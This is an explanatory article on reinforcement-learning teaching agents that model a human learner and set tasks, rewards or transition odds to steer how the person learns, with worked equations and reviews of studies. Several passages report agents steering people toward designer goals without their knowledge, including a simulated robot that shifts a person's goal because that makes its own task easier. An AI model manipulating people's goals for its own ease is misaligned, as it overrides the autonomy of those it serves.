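# Teaching agents that model a human learner and choose the learner's environment: how they steer learning and how they can be constrained

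## The learner, the teaching agent and prediction errors

A teaching agent is a reinforcement learning system that has a model of how a person learns and uses it to choose the person's tasks, rewards or difficulty level, in order to steer the person toward a chosen way of thinking or acting. The models of human learning come mostly from psychology and computational neuroscience, and the methods for making these choices come from machine learning.

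Shin, Lee and Lee give a laboratory example in *In silico manipulation of human cortical computation underlying goal-directed learning*. A person plays a game in which a first choice leads to a second choice, and the second leads to an outcome. From one trial to the next, a program that the researchers call a task controller changes how reliably each choice leads where it led before and which goal the player has to pursue. The program picks these settings to raise or lower the player's state prediction error, which is roughly the player's surprise at where a choice has led.

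Reinforcement learning is the study of how a person, animal or machine can learn from rewards which actions to take. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, describe its typical problem with four elements. States are the situations a learner can be in, and actions are what the learner can do in each of them. Transitions are the moves between states that actions cause, often with some chance involved. Utilities, which most authors call rewards, measure the immediate worth of a state. They depend on the learner's needs, so water is worth more to a thirsty animal. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A good policy collects as much reward as possible over the long run, even if that means passing up a small reward now.

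The game has two learners in this sense, the player and the teaching agent. The player's states are the stages of the game, and the player's actions are the available choices. The agent's actions are settings of the game, and they succeed when the player's state prediction error moves towards the target. Shin and colleagues call this an asymmetric two-player game because the agent sets the conditions under which the player plays. They first trained the agent on simulated learners, which were computational models of human learning that they had fitted to the choices of 82 people, and then tested it on 21 other people.

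### Two prediction errors

A prediction error is the difference between what a learner expected and what happened. Learning rules use this error to correct the expectation. Two kinds of prediction error matter here because learning rules use them to correct different things.

The reward prediction error concerns how much reward arrives. Write V(s) for the value of state s, meaning the total reward the learner expects from that state onwards. The learner then acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. The error is

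δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learner corrects the old value by a fraction α of the error, so that V(s) becomes V(s) + αδ. The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose a player expects 10 cents and the trial ends with a payment of 25 cents. Nothing follows, so V(s′) is 0, and the error is 25 + 0 − 10 = 15. With a learning rate of 0.20 the new expectation is 10 + 0.20 × 15 = 13 cents.

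That rate is realistic for this sort of game. Gläscher, Daw and colleagues (2010), in *States versus Rewards*, estimated a rate of 0.20 from people's choices in a two-stage game that paid 0, 10 or 25 cents. They applied the rule to the value of an action in a state, written Q(s,a), rather than to the value of the state alone. They set γ to 1 because no one in their game had to choose between an earlier and a later reward.

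The state prediction error concerns where an action leads. Write T(s,a,s′) for the learner's estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. When the learner arrives in s′, the error is

δ = 1 − T(s,a,s′)

The learner raises the estimate for the transition that occurred by a fraction η of the error and multiplies the estimates for the other transitions by 1 − η, which keeps the total at one. Suppose a player believes that the left button leads to a green screen with probability 0.7 and a pink screen with probability 0.3, presses it, and gets pink. The error is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With η at 0.21, the value Gläscher and colleagues estimated, the probability of pink rises to 0.3 + 0.21 × 0.7 = 0.447, and that of green falls to 0.7 × 0.79 = 0.553.

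*The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* illustrates both errors with a trip to buy coffee. A free donut with the order produces a positive reward prediction error, and decaffeinated coffee in place of the usual cup produces a negative one. Finding the shop closed for maintenance produces a state prediction error. The state prediction error, as defined above, has no sign and ranges from 0, for an outcome the learner was certain of, to 1, for an outcome the learner thought impossible.

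This prediction error also persists with experience if the world itself is random. If an action leads to one state 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, a player who knows these odds exactly still has an average error of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. At even odds the average error is 0.5, however long the player practises. Whoever controls the transition probabilities can therefore directly change the size of this error.

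People seem to learn transitions without any reward. In the first half of their experiment, Gläscher and colleagues told 18 people which button to press on each of 80 trials and paid them nothing, so they could learn only where each button led. They then told the participants how much each final state would pay and let them choose freely. On the first free choice, 13 of the 18 picked the better button. Guessing would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so this is weak evidence by itself, but a second analysis supports it. The researchers refitted their learning model 1,000 times with the first half's trials in a shuffled order, and 99.6% of the shuffled versions explained people's later choices less well than the true order did. The particular sequence of transitions each person saw therefore influenced their later choices.

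### Model-free and model-based learning

Each error drives a different way of learning. Model-free learning uses reward prediction errors to build up a value for each action from past rewards, without recording what the action leads to. Model-based learning uses state prediction errors to build a model of the world, then plans with it. This model is the learner's own, not the teaching agent's model of the learner. Model-free learning is quick and takes little effort but is slow to adjust, and researchers associate it with habit. Model-based learning takes more effort but can respond at once to a change in goals, so it is also called goal-directed learning.

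A player can plan by using transition estimates to calculate the expected value of each button. If the green screen is worth 25 cents and the pink one 10, a left button that leads to green with probability 0.7 and otherwise to pink is worth 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 10 = 20.5 cents, and a right button with the opposite odds is worth 14.5. If both buttons instead lead to each screen with probability one half, each button is worth 17.5 cents, and even a player with a perfectly accurate model of the game has no reason to prefer one to the other.

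Both strategies lead people towards rewarded choices, so telling them apart from behaviour requires a carefully designed task. The standard one is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, gave to 17 people for 201 trials each. On each trial, the person first chose between two options. Each option led to its usual second-stage state 70% of the time and to the other state 30% of the time. There the person chose again and either won money or did not. The transition odds stayed fixed, while the chances of winning drifted slowly to keep people learning.

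Model-free learners and planners respond differently when a rare transition ends in a win. Say a player presses left, lands unexpectedly on pink, and wins there. A model-free learner presses left again because that press was followed by money. A planner switches to the right button because pink now seems more attractive and the right button leads there more reliably. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in their participants' choices. In the best-fitting model, the median participant gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones, though the weights varied considerably between individuals.

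It is less settled whether two separate brain systems produce this mixture. In brain scans, Gläscher and colleagues found that activity in parts of the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex followed the state prediction error, while activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, followed the reward prediction error. *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* reports a similar division in scans of 28 people. But Daw and colleagues found that the striatal signal also carried model-based predictions, which they took as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner. In a Caltech thesis that takes up later doubts about the model-free system, Ding found both kinds of learning signal in the striatum. A teaching agent does not need to resolve this question if a mixture of the two strategies predicts what people will do.

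More planning also does not always lead to better results. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players of the original two-step task across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness, and found that those who planned earned no more than those who relied on habit. When the researchers redesigned the task so that planning earned more, people planned more. Steering a learner towards goal-directed learning may therefore help the learner a lot in one environment and not at all in another.

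The versions of the task closer to Shin and colleagues' game do reward planning. In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019), 24 people played for silver, red and blue tokens whose exchange rates into cents changed on every trial. A planner can read the new rates and switch to a different token at once, whereas a model-free learner has to relearn by trial and error. In the paper's simulations, the planner chose better in every condition.

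Kim and colleagues also varied the transition odds between 90/10 and 50/50, because the size of prediction errors indicates how reliable each strategy is. A run of large state prediction errors suggests that the learner's model of the game is poor, so plans based on it deserve less trust. Large reward prediction errors likewise suggest that values learned from past rewards are less reliable. *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O’Doherty, 2014) proposes that the brain gives more control to whichever strategy has recently been more reliable. The behaviour that Kim and colleagues recorded broadly fits this account, though the effect of uncertainty depended on the rest of the task. People relied more on planning when they had more options, but fell back on model-free learning when they had many options and the transitions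 were also uncertain.

Shin and colleagues set out to exploit this link. They trained one version of their agent to make the state prediction error small, which should encourage goal-directed learning, and another to make it large, which should discourage it. Their workshop abstract describes these effects as known, while the abstract of *In silico manipulation of cortical computation underlying goal-directed learning* (Shin, 2022), which covers the same study, more cautiously describes them as intended. The caution seems right, because an agent that controls the error influences the learner's strategy only indirectly. A small error also doesn't mean that someone is learning a lot, since under the update rule above, a player whose predictions all come true has no reason to revise them.

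### Learner, teaching agent and designer

The learner is the person whose knowledge, strategy or behaviour changes. The teaching agent is the system that chooses the learner's environment, and the designer is the person or organisation that sets the agent's objective. One person can be both designer and learner, for example when they pick a target for their own practice, but in the experiment above the researchers were the designers and the participants were the learners.

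At each step of the control problem, the teaching agent observes what the learner does and uses the learner model to estimate what the learner now expects, values or knows. It then sets the environment parameters, such as the transition odds or the goal. The learner acts, experiences the consequences and changes a little, by update rules like the two above. The designer defines a score for the learner's new state, and the agent searches for the policy that earns the highest total score over the whole sequence. Each change alters how the learner will respond to the next setting, so the agent has to plan several steps ahead. The agent pursues the designer's objective by changing the learner through the learner's ordinary capacity to learn from experience.

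This formulation does not require the learner to share the target or know about it. Shin and colleagues used the same framework both to lower and to raise the state prediction error, changing only the objective. Neither objective included the players' preferences.

A teaching agent resembles a content recommender, which selects articles, songs or products to suit a person's tastes and, in the simplest case, takes those tastes as given. The teaching agent selects experiences for how they will change the person. Both can show the same items, so the difference is in the objective and in whether the system predicts changes in the person and acts on them.

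Advice, by contrast, is a claim that a person can compare with their own view and reject. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested one way to protect that freedom in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, 218 of whom were included in the main analysis. Some recorded their own judgment of a classroom scenario before they saw an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high among those who had judged first. The order made no statistically significant difference when the recommendation was sound. The scenarios were artificial, and the study did not establish that the benefit carries over to real classrooms. The safeguard also requires a recommendation that people can compare with their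 own judgment, and a player whose left button has become less reliable without notice experiences different results but receives no recommendation.

Researchers also build systems that design training tasks for other machines, and much of the mathematics carries over to teaching people. However, developers can copy a program, inspect it and restart it from an earlier state if a sequence of tasks goes wrong, and they can't do this with a person. The agent can only infer what someone has learned from what they do, and it can't undo a bad lesson by resetting them. That is why Shin and colleagues did the agent's trial and error on simulated learners. The outcome for real people therefore depends heavily on how accurate the learner model is.

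## How the agent builds a model of the learner

A teaching agent's model of a learner consists of a hidden state and two rules. The hidden state is a set of numbers that represent the person's knowledge, expectations or habits. A response rule turns those numbers into a probability for each possible action, and a learning rule updates the numbers after each experience. The agent uses the response rule to infer the hidden state from the person's actions, then uses both rules to predict how the person would act after a given exercise or a change to a game.

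### Knowledge tracing

The simplest hidden state has one yes-or-no entry per skill: either the student has mastered it or not. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1995, works this way. A tutoring program observes whether each answer is right or wrong, infers the probability P(L) that the student has mastered the skill, and predicts the next answer. Besides a starting value for P(L), the model needs the probability g that a student without the skill guesses correctly, the probability s that a student with the skill slips, and the probability t that one round of practice produces mastery. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

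P(L | correct) = P(L)(1 − s) / [P(L)(1 − s) + (1 − P(L))g]

and the program then allows for what the student learned from the practice itself:

new P(L) = P(L | correct) + (1 − P(L | correct))t

Suppose P(L) is 0.4, with a slip probability of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a learning probability of 0.2. A correct answer raises P(L) to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the practice raises it to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. The program then predicts a correct answer next time with probability 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.76. A wrong answer would have lowered P(L) to 0.26.

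Deep knowledge tracing replaces these equations with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a list of numbers as a running memory. After each exercise, the network uses the exercise and the student's result to update the list, then outputs the probability of a correct answer on every exercise in the collection. Nobody has to specify which exercises train which skill, because the network can learn from past students that success on one exercise predicts success on another. But no single number in the list represents mastery of a skill such as fractions, so a teacher can't inspect the list the way they can inspect P(L).

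### Models with prediction errors

In a two-stage game, the best choice depends on shifting odds and rewards, so a mastery probability is of little use. The agent observes the player's choices, where each one led, and the reward it produced. It infers how likely the player thinks each transition is, what value the player attaches to each action, and how much the player relies on planning. It uses these estimates to predict the player's next choice.

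To infer how much a person relies on planning, the agent needs a theory of how people switch between strategies. One such theory, from Lee and colleagues, is that the strategy that has recently been more reliable gains control. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies this theory to obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its model runs a model-free and a model-based learner side by side on the same trials. It estimates the model-free learner's uncertainty from the absolute size of its reward prediction errors, so an unexpected win counts as much as an unexpected loss. It makes a Bayesian estimate of the model-based learner's uncertainty from the history of state prediction errors.

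Control then moves between the two strategies at rates that depend on these estimates. Let P be the weight on planning, a the rate at which control moves towards planning, and b the rate at which it moves back. In a simple version, each trial changes P to P + a(1 − P) − bP. If P is 0.5 and a run of surprising transitions has set a to 0.1 and b to 0.3, P falls to 0.5 + 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.40. If the rates stayed at those values, P would settle at a / (a + b) = 0.25. The player's overall value for an action is P times the planned value plus 1 − P times the model-free value, and the response rule makes actions with higher overall values more likely.

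Kim and colleagues added the number of options to this account. They expected that offering four second-stage options instead of two would overload planning. They fitted 117 variants of the model, including the 2014 original, to each person's choices. In the winning variant, contrary to their expectation, more options pushed players towards planning, although high uncertainty could cancel this effect. More options also made players' choices more exploratory. This variant remained well ahead when they compared only the best five. An agent that modelled uncertainty alone would therefore misjudge how a player responds to the same transition odds in a game with more options.

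The same reliability rule has uses outside games for money: *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* applies it to people learning to avoid pain.

### Recurrent networks fitted to choices

A recurrent network can learn the learning rule from data, so a researcher doesn't have to write it as in the models above. The network takes the learner's past choices and rewards as input, updates a memory that has no fixed meaning, and uses it to predict the next choice.

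Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, compared how well handwritten reinforcement learning models and a recurrent network predict people's choices. In their data, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options, each worth between 1 and 100 points, with payoffs that drifted over 150 trials. The researchers trained the models on 80% of the participants and tested them on people outside the training set. The best handwritten model predicted 60.6% of those people's choices and the recurrent network predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

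They then built a hybrid to find out where the handwritten model fell short. Like that model, the hybrid kept one running value per option and updated it according to the latest reward, but it used neural networks to find the update formula. It predicted 60.8%, which was not significantly better, so the handwritten model's formula was evidently not the problem. The more successful models had separate memory variables that kept a richer record of past events than one value per option.

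*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* suggests what this memory may contain. It covers a four-option task with the same range of points, and its models were discovered by a program rather than by a researcher. In those models, the latest reward overwrites the chosen option's old value. If a player values an option at 50 and receives 80, an incremental rule with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the value to 56, whereas overwriting moves it to 80. The values of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards. The latest reward thus encourages the player to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards encourage switching because they have raised the value of the alternatives. The difference would matter a great deal to a teaching agent, because generous early rewards for the target option help to establish it under the incremental rule but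 make the player more likely to leave it under the overwriting rule.

Recurrent networks need a lot of data, and in Eckstein and colleagues' tests the network's lead grew with the number of people in the training set. An agent can still use a recurrent network as a simulated learner even if nobody can interpret it, because the agent only needs the network's predictions. Dezfouli and colleagues used one this way to train an agent that steers people's choices.

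### Inferring how a person's internal model changes

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, also infer the learning rule from data, but they keep a hidden state that people can interpret. Their learner operates a robot remotely and has an internal model of it, θ (theta), such as a belief about how far the robot lags behind a command. The researchers use the robot's positions and the person's commands to jointly infer θ at each moment and the rule by which it changes, and they predict the next θ and the next command.

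The method assumes that people give roughly the best command for what they currently believe. In state x, the probability of command u is proportional to exp(Q(x,u;θ)), where Q is the long-run value the command would have if θ were correct. The internal model at the next step depends on where it started and on everything the person has seen and done since:

θ(t+1) = f(θ(0), states up to t+1, commands up to t)

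The function f is a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. Training adjusts f to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, so nobody has to measure θ directly. But every change in θ changes the best way to operate the robot, and calculating that would normally require solving a new reinforcement learning problem at each time step. Tian and colleagues avoid this by treating the robot's physics as linear and the person's costs as quadratic. Control theory has an exact solution for that case, which gives a formula simple enough to use in training.

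The robot then plans with θ as part of the state of the world. It executes an equal blend of its own command and the person's, and its reward at each step is

r = −‖θ − θ*‖² − ‖u − u_H‖²

where θ* is the correct internal model, u is the command the robot executes and u_H is the command the person gave. The first term penalises errors in the person's understanding, and the second penalises the robot for intervening.

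Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose true learning rule they knew. In a lunar lander game, the simulated person had to learn how strongly the engines tilt the craft. In a robot-arm task, a faulty motor made the arm lag in one direction. Each task had one simulated person who adjusted θ after every observation and another who ignored small discrepancies. The network learned to predict θ from 50 demonstrations in each environment. The robot then corrected θ faster than unassisted practice or random interference, and about as fast as a robot given the true learning rule.

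In three of the four combinations, the robot stopped intervening once the simulated person's internal model was accurate enough. The exception was the arm task with the person who ignored small discrepancies, where small errors no longer caused any learning and the robot had to keep intervening. The robot stops because, when θ equals θ*, the first term of the reward is zero and further intervention only lowers the reward. Stopping at an accurate model therefore depends on the designer including a penalty for intervening and setting θ* to the truth.

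Another set of simulations concerned the person's goals. The simulated person understood the arm and wanted to put an object in one of three trays, but hadn't noticed that only one had enough room. The robot was rewarded for completing the task by its own standard with little intervention, and its reward had no term for changing the person's mind. A robot with a model of how goals change intervened heavily at the start, shifted the person's goal, and then needed to intervene less. A robot that treated the person's goals as fixed eventually gave up and carried out the person's commands. An agent can therefore change what someone wants because doing so makes its own task easier.

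In the study with real people, 12 participants supplied data for the learner model and 10 others took part in the test. They used finger gestures in front of a webcam to move a robot arm around four targets, while software made the arm drift to one side. Each participant used one version of the arm that taught and one that did not, in varying order, for three rounds of about a minute each. The teaching version exaggerated the drift at the start so that people would notice it sooner. People's commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with this version than with the other.

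This evidence is modest because all the participants had technical backgrounds and the researchers measured their commands while the robot was still blending in its own. The result therefore does not show how well people would do alone afterwards. Participants also did not report performing better or understanding the robot better with teaching. Tian and colleagues think the sessions may have been too short for people to notice a difference. If so, learners' own reports would be a poor way to detect that an agent has changed their behaviour, at least over a few minutes.

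### Fitting a person, and telling models apart

To fit a model to one person, a program tries a set of parameters, such as a learning rate and a degree of randomness. It steps through that person's trials and multiplies the probabilities the model gave to the person's choices. It repeats this with other sets of parameters and keeps the one with the highest product. Kim and colleagues fitted each participant separately. Tian and colleagues fitted one average learner to all 12 people, which needs less data from each person but misses individual ways of learning. They warn that if people have a bias the method leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will compensate with a wrong θ, and the robot may influence people in unintended ways.

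A good fit does not guarantee correct parameters. One check is parameter recovery, in which researchers generate artificial choices from known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and see whether the fit recovers the parameters. Kim and colleagues' winning model passed this test on its main parameters. Whether a model passes depends partly on the environment, as Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) found in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*. Their simulated players paid to uncover rewards in a branching tree before choosing a path through it, and looked one, two or three steps ahead. In a tree two levels deep, the players' behaviour did not reveal how far they looked, and the method for inferring this was right a third of the time, no better than guessing. In a tree six levels deep it was right 72% of the time,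 though no tree was best by every measure.

A teaching agent therefore faces a conflict between steering the learner and finding out about them. Suppose that, to discourage planning in a two-stage game, an agent sets even transition odds, which keep the state prediction error high. A perfect planner's first choices then look random, so the agent learns less about whether the player is planning.

In knowledge tracing, two different sets of parameters can fit the same average results. The student in the earlier example had a starting P(L) of 0.4 and a guess probability of 0.2. A second model could instead use a P(L) of 0.3 and a guess probability of 0.3. If the slip and learning probabilities are the same, both models predict that 48% of such students answer the first question correctly and 56.4% the second. Their predicted averages also agree on every later question, so class averages can't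 distinguish them. But after one correct answer, the first model puts mastery at 0.80 and the second at 0.65. A tutor that moves on at 0.75 would start a new topic under the first model and give more practice under the second. Patterns within individual students' answers can help determine which model fits better.

Different theories can also predict the same choices. In the two-step task, repeating the first choice after a rare transition and a win counts as a sign of model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) examines a rival explanation, that people plan but sometimes select a whole sequence, such as "left, then right", as a single action. If the sequence ends in a win, a planner has a reason to repeat it whichever screen came up in between, and so looks model-free. The two explanations make the same prediction only because the task ends in either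 a win or no win. When Morris and Cushman changed the outcomes to a range from −5 to 5 points, the predictions differed, and in two experiments people showed signs of both model-free learning and action sequences.

Misunderstanding the task can have a similar effect. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* reports that someone who plans with a wrong idea of the task can easily look like a mixture of planner and model-free learner, and that participants often misunderstand it. Some of the model-free weight that Daw and colleagues estimated may therefore reflect confusion. The difference matters for an agent because clearer instructions could help a confused planner but would do little to change a habit.

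### Habit and working memory in place of value learning

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, raises a more fundamental challenge by questioning whether people learn values from rewards at all in some standard tasks. Collins reanalysed seven datasets with a total of 594 participants. In most of them, people learned by trial and error which of three responses was correct for each of two to six pictures. People can rely mostly on working memory, the short-term store for a handful of items, when there are only a few pictures. Adding pictures overloads it, which makes the effects of whatever slower process is also involved easier to see.

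If that slower process were value learning, each failure would lower the value of the wrong response, and people would avoid repeating mistakes. They did so when there were few pictures. With six pictures, in four of the five datasets that tested that many, people who made an error were about as likely to repeat an old mistake as to make the other possible one. Late in learning, people in two of the datasets were more likely to repeat the old mistake.

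The model that fitted best combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens the link between a picture and a response each time the person makes that response, whether right or wrong. In simulations, the habit process alone performed no better than chance. When working memory had half the weight in the choices, the simulated learner picked the right response more often, the habit process strengthened that response, and the result looked like ordinary value learning. This could explain why value-learning models have fitted so many experiments well.

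If Collins is right, a teaching agent that relies on reward prediction errors could mispredict how a person learns when there is a lot to remember. Its model would predict that repeated failures make an action less likely, but each repetition would strengthen the habit. The agent would do better to have the person perform the target action often, and to introduce new material gradually so that working memory can still use the feedback. The findings do not apply directly to agents that manipulate the state prediction error, because these tasks had no second stage for a person to plan towards.

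It remains unclear how much people rely on memory and how much on value learning. Eckstein and colleagues' results also point to a larger role for memory, but *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* supports value learning. In two preregistered studies, with 504 and 158 participants, people kept assigning value to irrelevant features of their choices even when they clearly understood that these features did not predict reward, which led them to choose worse. Deliberate memory for outcomes does not readily explain this. Morris and Cushman's experiments also support some model-free value learning. An agent could keep both kinds of learner model and prefer settings that should work under either.

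### When the agent changes the task

Unlike most users of these models, a teaching agent fits a model to behaviour in one environment and then changes the environment. Godara, Callaway and Mattar (2026), in *Adversarial construction as a potential solution to the experiment design problem in large task spaces*, note that models which fit one task often fail in another, and that fitted parameters can shift substantially when only superficial features of a task change. The agent's search makes this worse because it looks for the settings with the largest predicted effect, and these tend to include settings where the model overestimates the effect.

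Godara and colleagues used such a search to choose which environment to test people in next. Their participants predicted the next item in a sequence of 50 zeros and ones. Four numbers defined each environment: how often a hidden source switched from each of its two states to the other, and how often each state produced a one. The researchers first fitted a recurrent network to the predictions of 100 people in an environment resembling flips of a biased coin. They then searched for the environment in which the fitted network would do worst compared with an ideal learner, recruited 100 new people for it, refitted the network to all the data, and repeated the process.

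The first environment the search found was an almost perfect alternation of zeros and ones. A network trained on coin flips had learned only to track which outcome was more common, which doesn't help when both are equally common. People did much better than the network predicted, presumably because they noticed the pattern. In later rounds, the search found long stable runs with rare switches and sequences with an occasional odd item. People did better than the network predicted in every round, though by the sixth environment the gap had almost closed.

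Across 14 environments and 1,400 people, networks trained on the deliberately difficult environments had smaller worst-case errors than networks trained on randomly chosen ones. They also matched people's choices more closely on two new sequences, despite having less training data. These results suggest that before an agent steers anyone, designers should search for the settings where its learner model is most likely to be wrong and collect human data there. It is unclear how far this approach extends, because four numbers are few compared with the possible settings of a school course or a commercial game. Each participant also saw only one environment, so the study did not test whether a model can follow the same person from one environment to the next, as a teaching agent must.

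Another approach is to simulate how people solve problems instead of fitting a function to their answers. *Model Human Learners* (MacLellan, 2025) uses simulated students that start with basic arithmetic and learn skills from demonstrations and feedback. If the tutor puts a 6 in a denominator box, the simulated student searches for operations that would give 6, finds that multiplying the two denominators does, and turns this into a general procedure. It then uses feedback on later problems to refine when it applies the procedure. MacLellan did not fit the simulated students to human data, but compared them with the results of two existing experiments.

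The first experiment gave 79 students fraction problems either grouped by type or in mixed order. Mixed order halved the odds of a correct answer during practice but multiplied them by 2.35 on the final test. The simulated students showed both effects, with odds ratios of 0.40 in practice and 7.75 on the test. The second experiment had 202 people on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, work out the hidden rule in arithmetic puzzles. In some puzzles, only the right procedure gave a whole number, and in others, wrong procedures did too. On the hard puzzles, people got 19.1% right with the first design and 8.8% with the second, and the simulated students got 19.6% and 10.0%.

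The close match in the puzzles is probably due partly to their design, which kept people from using what they already knew. In the fractions experiment, the simulated students got every first problem wrong, while real students got 53.8% of them wrong because many already knew some fractions. A designer could therefore use the model to predict which order of problems would work better on average, but not how well a particular student would do. MacLellan points to ways of estimating prior knowledge, but they need data from people, which a designer does not have for a lesson nobody has tried.

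## How the agent chooses the environment

To choose an environment, the agent needs a model of the learner, a measure of success, and a way to weigh immediate effects against later ones. Researchers usually write this choice as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. This process assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

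### The decision problem

The agent's state combines x, the state of the task, with h, the learner's internal state. In a two-stage game, x is the stage the learner has reached, and h includes the learner's estimates of where each button leads. The agent's action e is a setting of the environment parameters, such as the transition odds for the next trial. The learner model and the rules of the game together determine P(x′,h′ | x,h,e), the probability that setting e moves the task to x′ and the learner to h′. The reward R(x,h,e) rises as the learner gets closer to the designer's target, and designers often subtract a penalty for altering the environment.

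The highest total reward the agent can expect from a given state is then

W(x,h) = max over e of [ R(x,h,e) + γ Σ P(x′,h′ | x,h,e) W(x′,h′) ]

where the sum covers every possible next state and γ discounts later rewards, as it does for the learner. The first term is the immediate effect of a setting. The second is the value of the condition in which the setting leaves the learner. An agent with γ at 0 ignores the second term and looks only one step ahead.

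### Raising and lowering the state prediction error

Suppose an action leads to outcome X with probability p and otherwise to Y, and the learner estimates the probability of X as T. The state prediction error is then 1 − T after X and T after Y, so its mean is

p(1 − T) + (1 − p)T

| Situation | p | T | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner has learnt stable 0.9/0.1 odds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
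| The learner has learnt stable even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| The agent has just reversed the 0.9/0.1 odds | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 |

An agent that maximises the error would choose the reversal, but the effect wears off as the learner adjusts. With the learning rate of 0.21 that Gläscher and colleagues estimated, the mean error falls from 0.82 on the first trial to 0.69 on the second, 0.58 on the third and just under 0.50 on the fourth, and then back towards 0.18. A single reversal therefore produces more error than even odds for only three trials. The agent can do better by switching again whenever T crosses one half, so that the outcome the learner expects less is always the more likely one. This keeps the mean error at 0.50 or above, but only if the agent knows which outcome the learner expects. Even odds give a mean error of exactly 0.50 whatever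 the learner believes, so they are a safe choice for an agent with a poor model of the learner.

If it had only these three settings, an agent that minimises the error would keep the odds at 0.9/0.1. If it could set any odds, it would make X certain. The error would be 0.1 on the next trial and then fall towards zero as the learner came to expect X every time. If the goal also stayed fixed, a model-free learner who repeated whatever had been rewarded before would soon do as well as a planner. The designer chose a small error to encourage planning, but the agent would have achieved it with a trivial task that gives nobody a reason to plan. The designer can block this shortcut by limiting the odds the agent may set, or by changing the goal often enough that habits stop working.

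### Looking one step ahead or many

If the learner has learnt even odds, T is 0.5, and the formula gives a mean error of 0.50 on the next trial for every value of p. An agent that minimises the error one step at a time therefore has no reason to prefer any setting. An agent that plans ahead would set odds of 0.9/0.1, because the error will shrink as the learner adjusts to them. With the same learning rate as before, the total error over ten trials would average about 3.2, compared with 5.0 under even odds.

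Sometimes the agent has to move the learner away from the target first. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) calculated the best way to train a simulated dog to walk home along a row of four tiles. The dog is a model-free learner with a table of values, one for each move on each tile. The teacher's state consists of the dog's position, its latest move and the table, and the teacher's action is a reward or punishment. The teacher receives a penalty of 1 for each step until the table favours the homeward move on every tile.

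The dog starts on the tile next to its home and goes back to that tile each time it gets home. If the teacher rewarded only homeward moves, the dog would rarely visit the other tiles and would learn little about them. The best teacher first draws the dog to the far end with as little reward and punishment as possible, and then teaches the homeward move on each tile. When the teacher knew the dog's learning rate and discount factor, this took 11 steps on average for any values within the range where this kind of learning works, so slow learners needed no more steps than fast ones.

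Chuang and colleagues recruited 791 people to teach such dogs online without knowing the dogs' learning parameters. These people taught fairly efficiently when the dog learned fast and gave little weight to future rewards, though still less well than the best policy.

Planning ahead takes far more computation than choosing for one trial at a time. If the agent has five settings and each trial has two possible outcomes, a one-step choice requires it to compare ten cases, while looking ten trials ahead gives ten billion possible sequences. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) proves that steering someone who plans a fixed number of steps ahead is computationally no easier than steering someone who considers only the immediate reward. Agents avoid checking every sequence by learning a policy from many simulated games.

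Planning also requires more data than choosing one step at a time, because the learner model must predict how the person will change over a series of settings, not just their next response. Nobody has yet tried some of these settings on people, and any error in the model carries forward from each step to the next.

### When the agent can't see the learner's state

Chuang and colleagues' teacher could read the dog's table of values. No agent can read a person's expectations this way, which makes teaching people a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent replaces the unknown h with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the learner might be in. The mastery probability P(L) in knowledge tracing is a belief about one skill.

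Suppose an agent has reversed the odds on a player's left button and can't tell whether the player has caught on. It gives equal probability to a player who still expects X with probability 0.9 and to one who now expects it with probability 0.1. Under the reversed odds, the mean error would be 0.82 for the first player and 0.18 for the second, or 0.50 on average. The player's goal is X, and the learner model predicts that the first player would press left 80% of the time and the second 30%. If the player presses left, the probability that they have not caught on rises to

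0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

and the expected error on that press rises to 0.73 × 0.82 + 0.27 × 0.18 = 0.65. The agent would then have a reason to keep the reversed odds.

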